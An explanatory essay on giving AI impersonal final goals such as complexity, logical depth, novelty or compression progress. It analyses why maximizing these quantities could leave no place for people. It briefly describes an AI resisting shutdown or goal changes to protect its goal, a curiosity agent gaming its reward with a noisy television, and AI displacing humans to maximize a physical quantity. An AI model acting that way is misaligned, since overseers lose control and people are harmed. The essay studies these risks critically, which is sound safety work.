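# Complexity, novelty, empowerment, open-endedness and continued evolution as final goals for AI

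## What it means to give an AI an impersonal goal

Most plans for making powerful artificial intelligence safe give the AI a goal defined in terms of people, such as doing what its users ask, serving human welfare or learning what humans value. A smaller group of proposals gives it an impersonal goal, meaning one whose definition mentions no one's welfare, wishes or rights. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that an AI should seek data it can learn to compress, and Elon Musk has argued for an AI that aims to understand the universe. Others would have machines maximize complexity, keep options open or keep evolution going.

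A designer might read many lists of human values and trust none of them, because the lists contradict one another, most leave out animals, and all look like products of their time. The designer might instead give a very capable AI a single instruction: make the universe more complex. A forest is more complex than a desert, and a living brain is more complex than a dead one, so an AI that followed the instruction seems likely to protect much of what the designer cares about, without anyone having to write down what that is. But the AI may be able to choose among far more than forests and deserts, and whether it protects those things depends on what it then chooses.

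### Goals, means and the beings that count

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. If an AI's only terminal goal is complexity, it has reason to protect a forest only as a means of preserving complexity, and it loses that reason when something more complex could occupy the same land.

Impersonal goals differ from goals that merely favour no species. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a scenario analysis, contrasts an anthropocentric ethics, which places intrinsic value only on human things, with a universalist one, which values some phenomenon equally wherever it occurs. "Make every sentient being happy" is universalist in this sense, but its definition still refers to someone's welfare. "Make the universe more complex" does not. It has no term for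 moral patients, the beings whose interests count morally in their own right. Two worlds could therefore get the same score although one is full of contented creatures and the other has no creatures at all. (Some philosophers think a thing can be good without being good for anyone, and they would not count this as a flaw.)

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see what its designer had in mind and pursue that. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any terminal goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI with that skill might understand that its designer loves forests, but unless its goals already gave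 that some weight, it would treat the fact only as information that might be useful.

Bostrom states several limits to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also compatible with moral facts that would move any fully rational being, since an agent might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Both versions are claims about what is possible, and neither claim establishes which goals a given training method tends to produce. They imply that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they don't show that bad behaviour is likely.

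Bostrom adds that agents with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental ones. Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and to prevent changes to the goal. An AI whose terminal goal was complexity would therefore have a reason to resist a designer who tried to switch it off or change its goal.

### Why anyone would want such a goal

The designer's frustrations are common. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose an ethics that a human, a robot or an extraterrestrial could adopt. They base it on organized complexity, meaning structure that took a long history of computation or interaction to produce. They observe that the ethical systems of different cultures are often incompatible, and that people who hold them dogmatically end up in conflict. A common quantity would avoid the question of whose morality to use. AI companies share this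 discomfort. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Another worry is favouritism towards one species. Vidal and Delahaye argue that a purely human-centred ethics gives no basis for judging whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet teeming with life. They describe moral concern as a circle that has widened from the self to the group, the nation and humanity, and they extend it past living things to complexity in general. They also want a mathematically defined measure that could apply to a symphony, a microprocessor or a simulated world, and human flourishing has no such definition.

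The last motive is to avoid locking in current values. If a powerful agent tends to protect its terminal goals from change, an AI given the values of the 2020s might enforce them long after people had come to regret them. A goal that contains none of today's moral opinions appears to leave room for better ones.

I think a fair reader should grant all four worries and still doubt the remedy.

Choosing complexity as the goal is a moral choice guided by human judgment. Vidal and Delahaye reject a rival measure, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass, partly because it would give a painting or a sculpture a value of zero. They also require a universal ethics to account for values that all societies share, such as the condemnation of murder and theft. This is a sensible way to pick a measure, but someone still has to decide whose examples of value the measure must fit, which raises again the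 question of whose morality the AI should follow. The worry about freezing also remains, since an AI that protects its terminal goal would protect complexity just as stubbornly if complexity turned out to be a mistake.

There are also ways to keep values open without dropping people from the goal. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) says that people often first react to the problem by proposing one simple design, and he recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants for its model Claude, disclaims any fixed set of "correct" values and treats ethics as an open field of inquiry. A defender of impersonal goals can reply that an AI that learns from humans will also learn their partiality to humans.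 This reply has some force and is probably the best reason to keep examining the alternatives.

### When the score and the value come apart

The designer chose complexity because it accompanied good things in every case they thought of. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a correlation tends to break down once someone optimizes the measure.

Suppose the options open to an AI have values to people spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each option's complexity score equals its value. One option in a million is an exception, such as a planet-sized machine that produces intricate patterns for nobody. It has a complexity score of 1,000 but a value of 0. The AI examines some number of randomly chosen options and carries out the one with the highest score.

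| Options examined | Chance of meeting an exception | Average worth of the option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

A designer who tested the score on a thousand options would find a perfect match 999 times out of 1,000. More searching would improve the results for a while. They collapse under hard optimization, which means searching so widely and powerfully that the outcome is close to the highest-scoring one possible. The outcome then depends on which arrangement of the world scores highest under the goal as written, regardless of what its author pictured.

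The disaster in the example follows from the exceptions it assumes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that whether real measures behave this way depends on their errors. The paper writes the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and calculates how the average of G among options scoring above a threshold m changes as m rises.

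In the mild case, G and ξ follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. As the score m rises, the average of G grows roughly as m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of score adds about three quarters of a point of what people wanted. G keeps rising with the score even though the correlation between them weakens among the top options.

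In the harsh case, the error has a heavy tail, meaning enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, and the largest errors tend to occur where G is small. As the threshold m rises, the average of G shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means that big errors are rarer. With k = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter. Oddly, the average falls faster when big errors are rarer, because of the particular way the example ties the error to the goal. Earlier work found a less dramatic failure when a heavy-tailed error is unrelated to a light-tailed goal, in which the goal stops short of its maximum no matter how high the score gets.

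Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harsh case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the milder outcomes need narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim seems better supported. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for empirical study of how common heavy tails are in practice, which suggests that the frequency of the harsh case is still unknown. Impersonal goals allow a more direct check than guessing how heavy the tails are, because their definitions are often short enough that one can work out what would score highest.

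### A tool, an ingredient or the whole goal

The same quantity can be used in very different ways. A biologist may use a complexity measure to compare organisms, and a programmer may add an exploration bonus to help a learning system get past a dead end. In both cases, a person decides what to use the quantity for and stops using it when it gives misleading results. Success in these uses is evidence that the quantity is useful over the range in which people have used it.

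Someone may also hold that complexity is one good thing among several, to be weighed against others such as fairness and the avoidance of suffering. This view is much easier to defend than the designer's instruction, but it needs care when an AI does the weighing. Suppose an AI maximizes a score that adds welfare, which cannot exceed 100 points, to 1% of complexity, which can reach a million points. Complexity can then contribute up to 10,000 points. If it already contributed 9,800, the AI would give up all the welfare to increase complexity by another 2%, because that increase is worth 196 points. A ceiling on the complexity term or a firm minimum for welfare would change the result.

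When the quantity is an AI's only terminal goal, no other goal can correct its errors. Vidal and Delahaye come close to this position when they define the good as whatever preserves and augments structural content, although they propose a foundation for ethics, not a design for a machine. Many arguments for impersonal goals are appealing because of the milder uses of the quantity, so it helps to check which use the evidence supports in each case.

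### How this bears on the AI of today

Developers currently build leading AI models by training a network to predict large amounts of text and then adjusting it with feedback that rewards some responses over others. They don't write a terminal goal into the model. A user can type "make the universe more complex" into a chatbot, but this is a request, which the developer's rules can override.

Some AI developers do write statements of values, which work through training. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's constitution directly shapes its behaviour, but warn that this behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Claude also uses the constitution to construct synthetic training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour its specification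 does not intend, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in new situations.

According to Maier and colleagues, a trained model would satisfy its objective exactly only if the network could represent the ideal solution, the training data matched the world perfectly and the training procedure found the best possible settings. In practice, all three conditions fail. This alone proves little, since an image classifier that errs once in a billion pictures also falls short of its objective. The size and direction of the errors matter more, and these are hard to foresee. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models come to behave as they do.

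The definition of complexity can therefore differ from what the designer wants, and the trained model can end up pursuing something other than what was defined, no matter how precise the formula is.

Two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also not trying to give their models an impersonal goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids models to adopt any goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, and lists self-preservation and gathering resources among the forbidden goals. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue even that on their own. Askell and colleagues do ask Claude to place terminal value on one thing, broad safety, which centrally means not undermining legitimate human oversight. They also want Claude to be honest and care about people, but they treat none of these as a quantity to maximize.

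Impersonal goals matter for two decisions that people still have to make. The first is what to train AI to pursue. A developer could reward novelty or complexity and hope that the model comes to care about it. The second is what to give power to. Someone who believes that complexity is the ultimate good has a reason to let machines take over the future if they would produce more of it, even if no one trained them to want it.

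### Three questions for any proposed goal

Before making either decision, one would want to know three things about the goal:

1. What arrangement of the world would score highest under the definition as written?
2. What connects that arrangement to the welfare of people and other moral patients?
3. What evidence exists that pursuing the goal leads where its defenders expect?

The designer's forest does not settle the first question, because a forest looks good compared with a desert, while the highest-scoring state would have to be better than every alternative. For the second, a correlation in the world so far is not enough, because the connection has to hold under hard optimization, as it might if only beings with lives worth living could produce the quantity in large amounts. On the third, a simulation run for a week on a small computer can show that a measure is workable or that it fails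 early, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent able to rearrange a planet.

The instruction to make the universe more complex is ambiguous, because "complexity" has several mathematical definitions, and whether a forest is more complex than a box of random noise depends on which one is used.

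## Complexity as the goal

"Complexity" could mean any of at least four measures used in computer science, and an AI would build a very different world depending on which one it maximized. The differences are easiest to see in three strings of a million binary digits: a million zeros, the record of a million tosses of a fair coin, and the first million binary digits of pi. Binary strings can also describe a photograph, a genome or the positions of the atoms in a forest, so a measure for strings can also be applied to worlds.

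### Four measures and three strings

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about what a source will produce. If the source emits symbol i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits per symbol is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects to building an ethics on entropy because somebody must first make an arbitrary choice of which feature to measure. A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits, and a source that always emits zero has an entropy of zero. For a million binary digits of pi, the entropy depends on what the observer takes into account. Someone who looks only at how often 0 and 1 occur finds them about equally common and calculates nearly a million bits, while someone who knows that the source is printing pi has no uncertainty and calculates zero.

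Kolmogorov complexity needs no probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every string. A very short program prints a million zeros. The coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a full copy, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Of all strings a million bits long, fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. The digits of pi look as irregular as the tosses, but a short program calculates them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

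Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced logical depth in 1988 to capture a kind of complexity that coin tosses lack. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, explains that organized objects in nature contain evidence of a long and eventful history. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, that program's running time is the number of steps in its most plausible history. The full definition also allows for programs that are nearly the shortest:

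D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

T(p) is the running time of program p, and |p| − K(p) is the number of redundant bits in p. The depth of x at significance s is therefore the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and has fewer than s redundant bits.

The limit on redundancy rules out a program that contains all million digits of pi and prints them. That program is fast, but nearly all of its bits are redundant. The fastest program that counts has to calculate the digits. For the coin tosses, the printing program is allowed because nothing in it is redundant, so the tosses are as shallow as the zeros. The digits of pi, which Vidal and Delahaye give as an example of large depth, are deep only compared with the other two strings, since good software calculates a million binary digits of pi in well under a second.

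Sophistication and the closely related effective complexity measure only an object's regularities, leaving out its accidental details. The score for a string x is the smallest K(S) among sets S of strings in which x is a typical member, meaning that K(S) + log₂|S| is close to K(x). The coin tosses score low because S can be the set of all million-bit strings, which takes few bits to describe. The zeros and pi also score low because S can contain just the one string, which has a short description. An object scores high only if its regularities take a long list of rules to describe, and that list can't be shortened.

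| Measure | Zeros | Coin tosses | Pi | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (from the frequency of 0 and 1) | 0 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Any even mixture of 0s and 1s |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | About 1,000,000 bits | Very low | Noise |
| Logical depth | Very low | Very low | Moderate | The result of a very long calculation with no shortcut |
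| Sophistication | Very low | Very low | Very low | A huge body of irreducible rules |

### Noise, gas and cold

An AI that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would fill every memory it could build with random bits. A description of a forest would score much lower than random bits of the same length, because the leaves resemble one another and the cells of each tree carry nearly the same genome, which makes the description easy to compress.

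Physicists use a version of entropy that counts the microscopic arrangements consistent with how a system looks on a large scale. It is highest for something like a gas that has spread out evenly. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a closed system evolves towards maximum entropy, and that without gravity this ends in heat death, where everything is uniform and nothing changes. An AI with this goal would have a reason to burn the forest. (Some thinkers nevertheless treat the production of entropy as nature's own direction.)

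A 2026 blog post argues against successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans, by describing someone who values complexity but keeps changing the definition. When told that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, they say they meant entropy. When told that entropy is highest in a dispersed gas, they switch to negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum entropy. But negentropy is highest when everything sits motionless at absolute zero. The post concludes that any such term fails as a goal when maximized, and that "intelligence" seems safer only because nobody has a formula for it.

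The objections to the three measures are right, but they don't establish the general conclusion. Noise, gas at equilibrium and a frozen uniform world all have low logical depth, so these objections don't apply to logical depth, which has to be tested separately.

### An ethics built on logical depth

Bennett wanted a measure that behaves as complexity seems to behave in living things. Adding a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient hardly changes the energy in the flask, but it introduces a product of billions of years of evolution. As the bacteria multiply, they use up much of the available energy but add little that wasn't already in the first cell. Depth fits both observations. Copying an object barely changes its depth, and Bennett proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves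 chance can do so only with low probability.

In the talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) asked whether mathematics could supply a less human-centred definition of good, and suggested depth. A good deed would then be one that builds something hard to replace. By this definition, books, species, cultures and people's thoughts have value, and destroying the last copy of anything is especially bad. Bennett noted that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He suggested averaging over the consequences as a possible answer, since the bombing of Hiroshima destroyed in a few seconds private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble. He did not expect many people to find a mathematical ethics appealing in practice.

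Vidal and Delahaye developed the idea into a system. They reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings score highest on it, and they reject measures of energy because these don't measure computation. Making an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy, for example, but the ingot is not especially complex. The number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy also doubled about every 18 months from the 1960s onwards, so energy is a poor guide to what a machine has computed. They see two values in the definition of depth. It starts from the shortest explanation, as good science does, and it gives a higher score to objects that would take longer to rebuild.

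Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives from this:

1. Preserve organized complexity. This covers endangered species, monuments, backups of data and theories with no present use. Non-Euclidean geometry once had no application, and relativity later depended on it.
2. Augment it. Because of the slow growth law, people can't create deep things quickly from nothing, so they have to build on earlier work.
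3. Recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer writes a piece, then records it, then helps to fund a music library, then supports a government that taxes people to build libraries. Each step protects the ones before it. The same imperative covers the Earth's climate and even a library's security system, which is simple in itself.

They also accept that preserving what something does can be enough, as with vacuum-tube computers, which nobody misses because newer machines perform the same operations. But they give no rule for when this is enough, so it is unclear whether a forest or a society would lose its protection once machines could do its work.

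### Copies, shares and people

Two identical books together have almost the same logical depth as one alone (LD(C₁ + C₂) ≈ LD(C₁)). Losing one of a hundred copies therefore matters little, and a member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a common one. Some things may even be discarded, such as large tables of prime numbers. It made sense to build them in the nineteenth century, but a computer now regenerates them so quickly that keeping them only takes up space.

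There is also the matter of where the complexity should be. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, which might be humans, countries or galaxies, and list five things that one could maximize. The global goal is the depth of everything taken together, so that duplicates count once. The other four goals combine the depths of the separate components, and they can disagree about which of two worlds is better:

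| Goal | What it maximizes | World with depths 10 and 10 | World with depths 1 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum | 20 | 31 |
| Egalitarian | The smallest | 10 | 1 |
| Elitist | The largest | 10 | 30 |
| Nashian | The product | 100 | 30 |

They leave the choice open and reply that an ethics based on happiness requires the same choice. That is partly fair, but such an ethics is limited to beings that can be happy, whereas a component in this scheme can be a galaxy or a hard drive. Even the egalitarian goal guarantees people a share only if someone has listed them as components.

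Duplicates raise a further difficulty. Bennett wanted to avoid the conclusion that many happy people are like many copies of a good book, scarcely more valuable than one. He answered that people's experiences overlap very little. When someone in the audience asked whether each tree is unique too, he guessed that individuality fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria. His answer works for people as they are, but a thousand identical happy minds would still have about the value of one. It also protects the information in a person more than the person, so if a machine could record someone's brain in enough detail, killing that person afterwards would destroy little depth.

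Vidal and Delahaye argue that killing someone is wrong because each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, and that injuring someone is wrong because it damages that structure. Applied strictly, their ethics would value a genius above an average person. They avoid this by adopting equal rights, which they consider most compatible with democracy and hence with social efficiency. A murderer is also a complex structure, but so is the society the murderer threatens, and they concede that preserving complexity may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting it. They accept that if totalitarian societies proved better at preserving and creating complexity "then they should be preferred", but they believe democracies do better. Happiness is not part of the foundation of their ethics, but it matters because happy people tend to build more.

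These verdicts mostly agree with ordinary morality. For equality, democracy and happiness, though, the agreement depends on the factual assumption that they increase depth in human societies, which may well be true. If an AI could get more depth from an unequal, miserable or empty world, nothing in the ethics itself would count against doing so.

### A million cells and 10¹⁵ steps

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell's colour at every step, based on its neighbours. Bennett used a small one to show depth growing from a simple start. Suppose an AI runs one with a million cells for 10¹⁵ steps, starting from a short pattern. A program that specifies the rule, the pattern and the number of steps can be very short, but running it takes 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10²¹ cell updates. If the final state can't be computed more quickly, any fast program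 for it must already contain much of the answer. Those bits are redundant, because the short program could have produced them. The final state would then have a depth of about 10²¹ steps, compared with roughly a million for the string of zeros.

That state fits into 125 kilobytes, less than an ordinary phone photograph. Neither it nor any of the states that led to it could hold anything like a person. A chip that updated all the cells at once, a billion times a second, would finish in under twelve days.

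All of this assumes that no shortcut exists, which is plausible but unproven. Some automata soon fall into a repeating cycle, and some rules are regular enough that a mathematician can calculate a distant step without working through the earlier ones. Bennett wrote in 2012 that no known system had been proven to generate depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. A proof would have to settle whether every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time, which was then an open question. Bennett argues that physical processes can produce deep objects efficiently if certain functions used in cryptography are as secure as people believe. Even then, depth can't grow forever. If an automaton runs for about as long as it takes to return to its starting state, it loses the evidence of its history and its state becomes shallow again.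 A million cells have 2^1,000,000 possible states, so a well-chosen rule could run far beyond 10¹⁵ steps before this happens.

One such automaton would not outscore the living Earth, since simulating billions of years of evolution would surely take far more than 10²¹ steps. But an AI optimizing hard for depth would not stop at one small grid, and would compare different uses of the same matter and energy. A forest uses much of its energy to grow leaves and cells like those it already has, which adds almost nothing to depth, while a computer running long calculations could use most of its energy to increase depth.

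The imperative to preserve gives the forest only limited protection. Bennett notes that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history behind it, so an AI could keep a sample of each genome, scan whatever else was hard to replace and use the land for computers. The highest-scoring state under the global goal therefore looks like an archive attached to an enormous computer, and no one would need to read the archive.

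Bitcoin mining is a small existing case of producing depth. To add a block to the currency's public record, computers do an immense amount of work searching for a number that passes a mathematical test. A program that copied all the winning numbers would run quickly, but it would be longer than a much slower program that searched for suitable numbers again. The record is therefore deep. Vidal and Delahaye present this as a practical link between depth and value, since the work makes the record almost impossible to forge. Zenil objects that mining raises the depth of the world while using up natural resources "without any evident benefit".

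### Depth as a guide for judgement

Defenders can reply that they never meant to have a machine apply the formula. No general procedure calculates logical depth. It is possible, with exponential effort, to prove that an object is deep, but never to prove that an object is shallow. Vidal and Delahaye accept that people will have to approximate depth, and they want decisions to consider several levels at once, from the individual to society. Used this way, depth is a reminder to people who already care about others that things which took a long time to make are hard to replace. This is good advice, and the automaton is not an argument against it.

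But the reply applies to only part of what Vidal and Delahaye propose. They write for robots and software agents as well as for humans, and they say it may be desirable to treat the rise of organized complexity as the utility function, the quantity to be maximized, in a utilitarian ethics. The difficulty of calculating depth also offers little protection once an AI is maximizing it. The AI could run a long calculation with no known shortcut and be fairly confident that the result was deep. The depth of a human life would be much harder to estimate, so the AI might favour the calculation if it preferred reliable gains.

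Zenil extends the reply, arguing that maximizing depth is defensible only as a general guiding principle. It gives little help in deciding whether to give money to charity, torture an animal or kill a neighbour, because any of these might raise or lower depth in the long run. A defender can always say that an act will increase depth later in some unforeseeable way, which Zenil compares to a religious appeal to a plan that people cannot see. The same problem arises with having more children, since more people may create more depth but may also exhaust the resources that future depth depends on.

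Zenil instead proposes a hybrid that uses different principles at different scales. For immediate decisions, people and machines would follow rules they can actually compute, such as simulating the likely outcomes and choosing the one with less unnecessary pain. For the long term, they could be guided by a measure such as depth, which nobody can calculate in full and therefore sets no final target. Zenil rates the hybrid as strong at both explaining and guiding moral behaviour, and rates maximizing depth as medium at explaining it and weak at guiding it. These ratings are his own assessments, and he reports no experiment to support them.

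The hybrid can protect the neighbour because its local rule mentions pain, so it is no longer a purely impersonal goal. It would still need a way to settle conflicts between the two scales, for instance when a large gain in depth required great suffering. Zenil acknowledges that without the local rule, humans "may become irrelevant to the LD approach" if something else could produce depth more efficiently. He also says that a general AI should adopt only an ethical framework that humans are willing to adopt, a condition that does not follow from any measure of complexity.

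### Other goals that physics can define

If depth fails as a final goal, some other physical quantity might do better. Tegmark explains that people keep looking for one because a goal stated in terms of particles, energy or entropy stays well defined however much the AI learns, while a goal stated in human terms may turn out to refer to nothing. For example, an AI built to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven could discover that there are no souls.

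Besides entropy, Tegmark lists several quantities that look definable:

- the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- causal entropy, a stand-in for how many future opportunities remain
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness, which one theory equates with integrated information

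He finds none of them clearly desirable. Consciousness is the strongest candidate, since on most reasonable accounts a universe without it has no meaning. But maximizing the amount of consciousness could favour 10 billion people in unbearable suffering over 9 billion happy ones.

Tegmark concludes that humans are an accident of history and not the best answer to any precisely stated problem in physics, so a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could better achieve it by eliminating them. One goal on his own list, maximizing how much matter takes the form of a chosen organism, is an exception. If that organism is the human being, the highest-scoring state is packed with human bodies, though the goal places no value on whether they live well. His claim still holds in a narrower form, that a quantity being well defined is no reason to expect people to exist at its maximum. Computing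 capacity is an example, much like logical depth, because an AI could increase it by turning inhabited land into computers.

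## Novelty and compression progress as the goal

A designer who rejects complexity as a goal might instead tell the AI to keep discovering things. Logical depth and competing measures of complexity depend on the state of the world, while a discovery goal depends on what the AI does, sees or learns. Researchers use the word "curiosity" for at least four quantities of this kind, and an AI that maximized one could behave very differently from one that maximized another.

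### Four quantities called curiosity

Novelty is distance from past behaviour. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 as a way of evolving solutions to a problem without rewarding progress towards one. Their algorithm keeps an archive of what earlier candidates did and gives a new candidate x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x among those in the archive and the current population. The designer has to decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.

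Prediction error is how wrong the agent's forecast was. If the agent gave an observation o the probability P(o), a common version is the surprise in bits:

E(o) = −log₂ P(o)

Information gain is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis ν about its environment a weight w(ν) before the observation and w(ν|o) afterwards. The gain is

G(o) = Σ w(ν|o) log₂ [w(ν|o) / w(ν)]

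On this basis, *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives an optimal way to explore a broad class of unknown environments.

Compression progress is the number of bits an agent saves on its past observations after its model of them improves:

R = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

L(h) is the number of bits the agent needs to encode h, the history of everything it has observed. Both lengths refer to the same history, and they depend on what the agent has learned, whereas Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the data.

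Surprise and information gain can differ, as a coin toss shows. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. It gives tails a probability of one quarter, so if the first toss lands tails, the surprise is 2 bits. The agent also learns that the coin is fair, an information gain of 1 bit. Every later toss still has a surprise of 1 bit, but the information gain is zero. An agent that maximized surprise could therefore watch the coin forever. Compression progress is also zero for the later tosses, because no one can find a shorter code for them. But an agent can make compression progress without any new observation, for example by realizing that a long string of digits in its memory comes from pi.

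### Mazes with and without walls

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that had a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks by copying and varying those with the highest scores.

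In some runs, the score was how close the robot finished to the goal. In others it was novelty, and a network scored well if its robot's final position was one no earlier robot had reached. In a third set of runs the scores were random. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, where a robot rewarded for closeness could get stuck. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Successes when rewarding closeness | Successes when rewarding novelty | Successes with random scores |
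|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many attempts as search that rewarded closeness to the goal, averaging 18,274 against 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning scores at random.

The last row of the table matters more for an AI's final goal. With two walls gone, the robot could leave the maze for a large empty area. A network could then earn a high score by sending its robot in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 5% of runs, which was not significantly better than rewarding closeness.

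Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search depends on limits to what can happen. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of easy ways to be different and has to learn to get around walls. Gravity had a similar effect when they evolved walking robots, because the number of ways to fall over is limited. Over 50 runs, robots bred for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred for distance. Lehman and Stanley warn that these results don't prove novelty search is better than searching for an objective. They also had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop, so they were using novelty as a means of reaching that goal.

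The results of novelty search also depend on how behaviour is defined. It did about as well when it compared robots by 200 positions along their routes as when it used only their final positions. When it used only their distance to the goal, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could be treated as behaving the same way.

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses deceptive mazes as a benchmark and defines behaviour by final position. It runs novelty search on two related mazes at once, which differ in start, target or layout. People still supply the mazes and the definition of behaviour.

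A powerful AI that pursued novelty would face few constraints. If its novelty score measured the distance between locations, the highest-scoring state would have machines scattered as widely as physics allows. If the score measured differences between arrangements of matter, the AI could fill planets with objects that differed from one another and served no purpose. A forest would count as one entry in the archive of past results, so keeping it alive would add no novelty.

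### The noisy television

An agent that maximizes prediction error has a different weakness. It will concentrate on whatever keeps its errors high, which could be pure noise or a pattern too difficult for its predictor to learn. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recalls that in 1990 he rewarded agents in proportion to their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. The weakness was described in follow-up work in 1991.

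Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 with neural networks. They had found that agents rewarded only for prediction error learned to play many video games surprisingly well. They then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random image. The agent could never predict the next image, so it kept getting rewarded for changing the channel. With the television there, agents took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, although some got there after enough training.

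In principle, an agent rewarded for information gain or compression progress has no reason to seek out pure noise, because there is nothing in noise to learn. But to measure compression progress exactly, the agent would have to re-encode its whole history each time its model changed, and in 2008 Schmidhuber listed finding an accurate substitute that needs less computation as future work. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, 2024) found in simulations that the best form of curiosity depends on the structure of the environment and on what the curiosity is for. Agents that sought a mixture of novelty and information gain always came close to the best possible performance.

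Experiments with people have not identified a single quantity that explains curiosity either. By 2025, researchers had successfully described human curiosity using novelty, surprise, information gain and the rate of progress, each in different experiments. All of this work treats curiosity as a way to explore well or as a model of behaviour, so it gives little evidence about an agent whose only goal is to satisfy its curiosity.

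### Science and art as saved bits

Schmidhuber makes the most ambitious case for any of the four. He argues that scientists, artists and comedians are all looking for data that they can learn to compress. In his account, a discovery is an unusually large improvement in compression. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code, yet it greatly reduces the number of bits needed to record the paths of falling apples. Einstein's general relativity saved more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

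He distinguishes beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it in few bits, and it is interesting while that number is still falling. If B is the beauty of some data to a particular observer, its interest is the rate of change of B over time:

I ∝ ∂B/∂t

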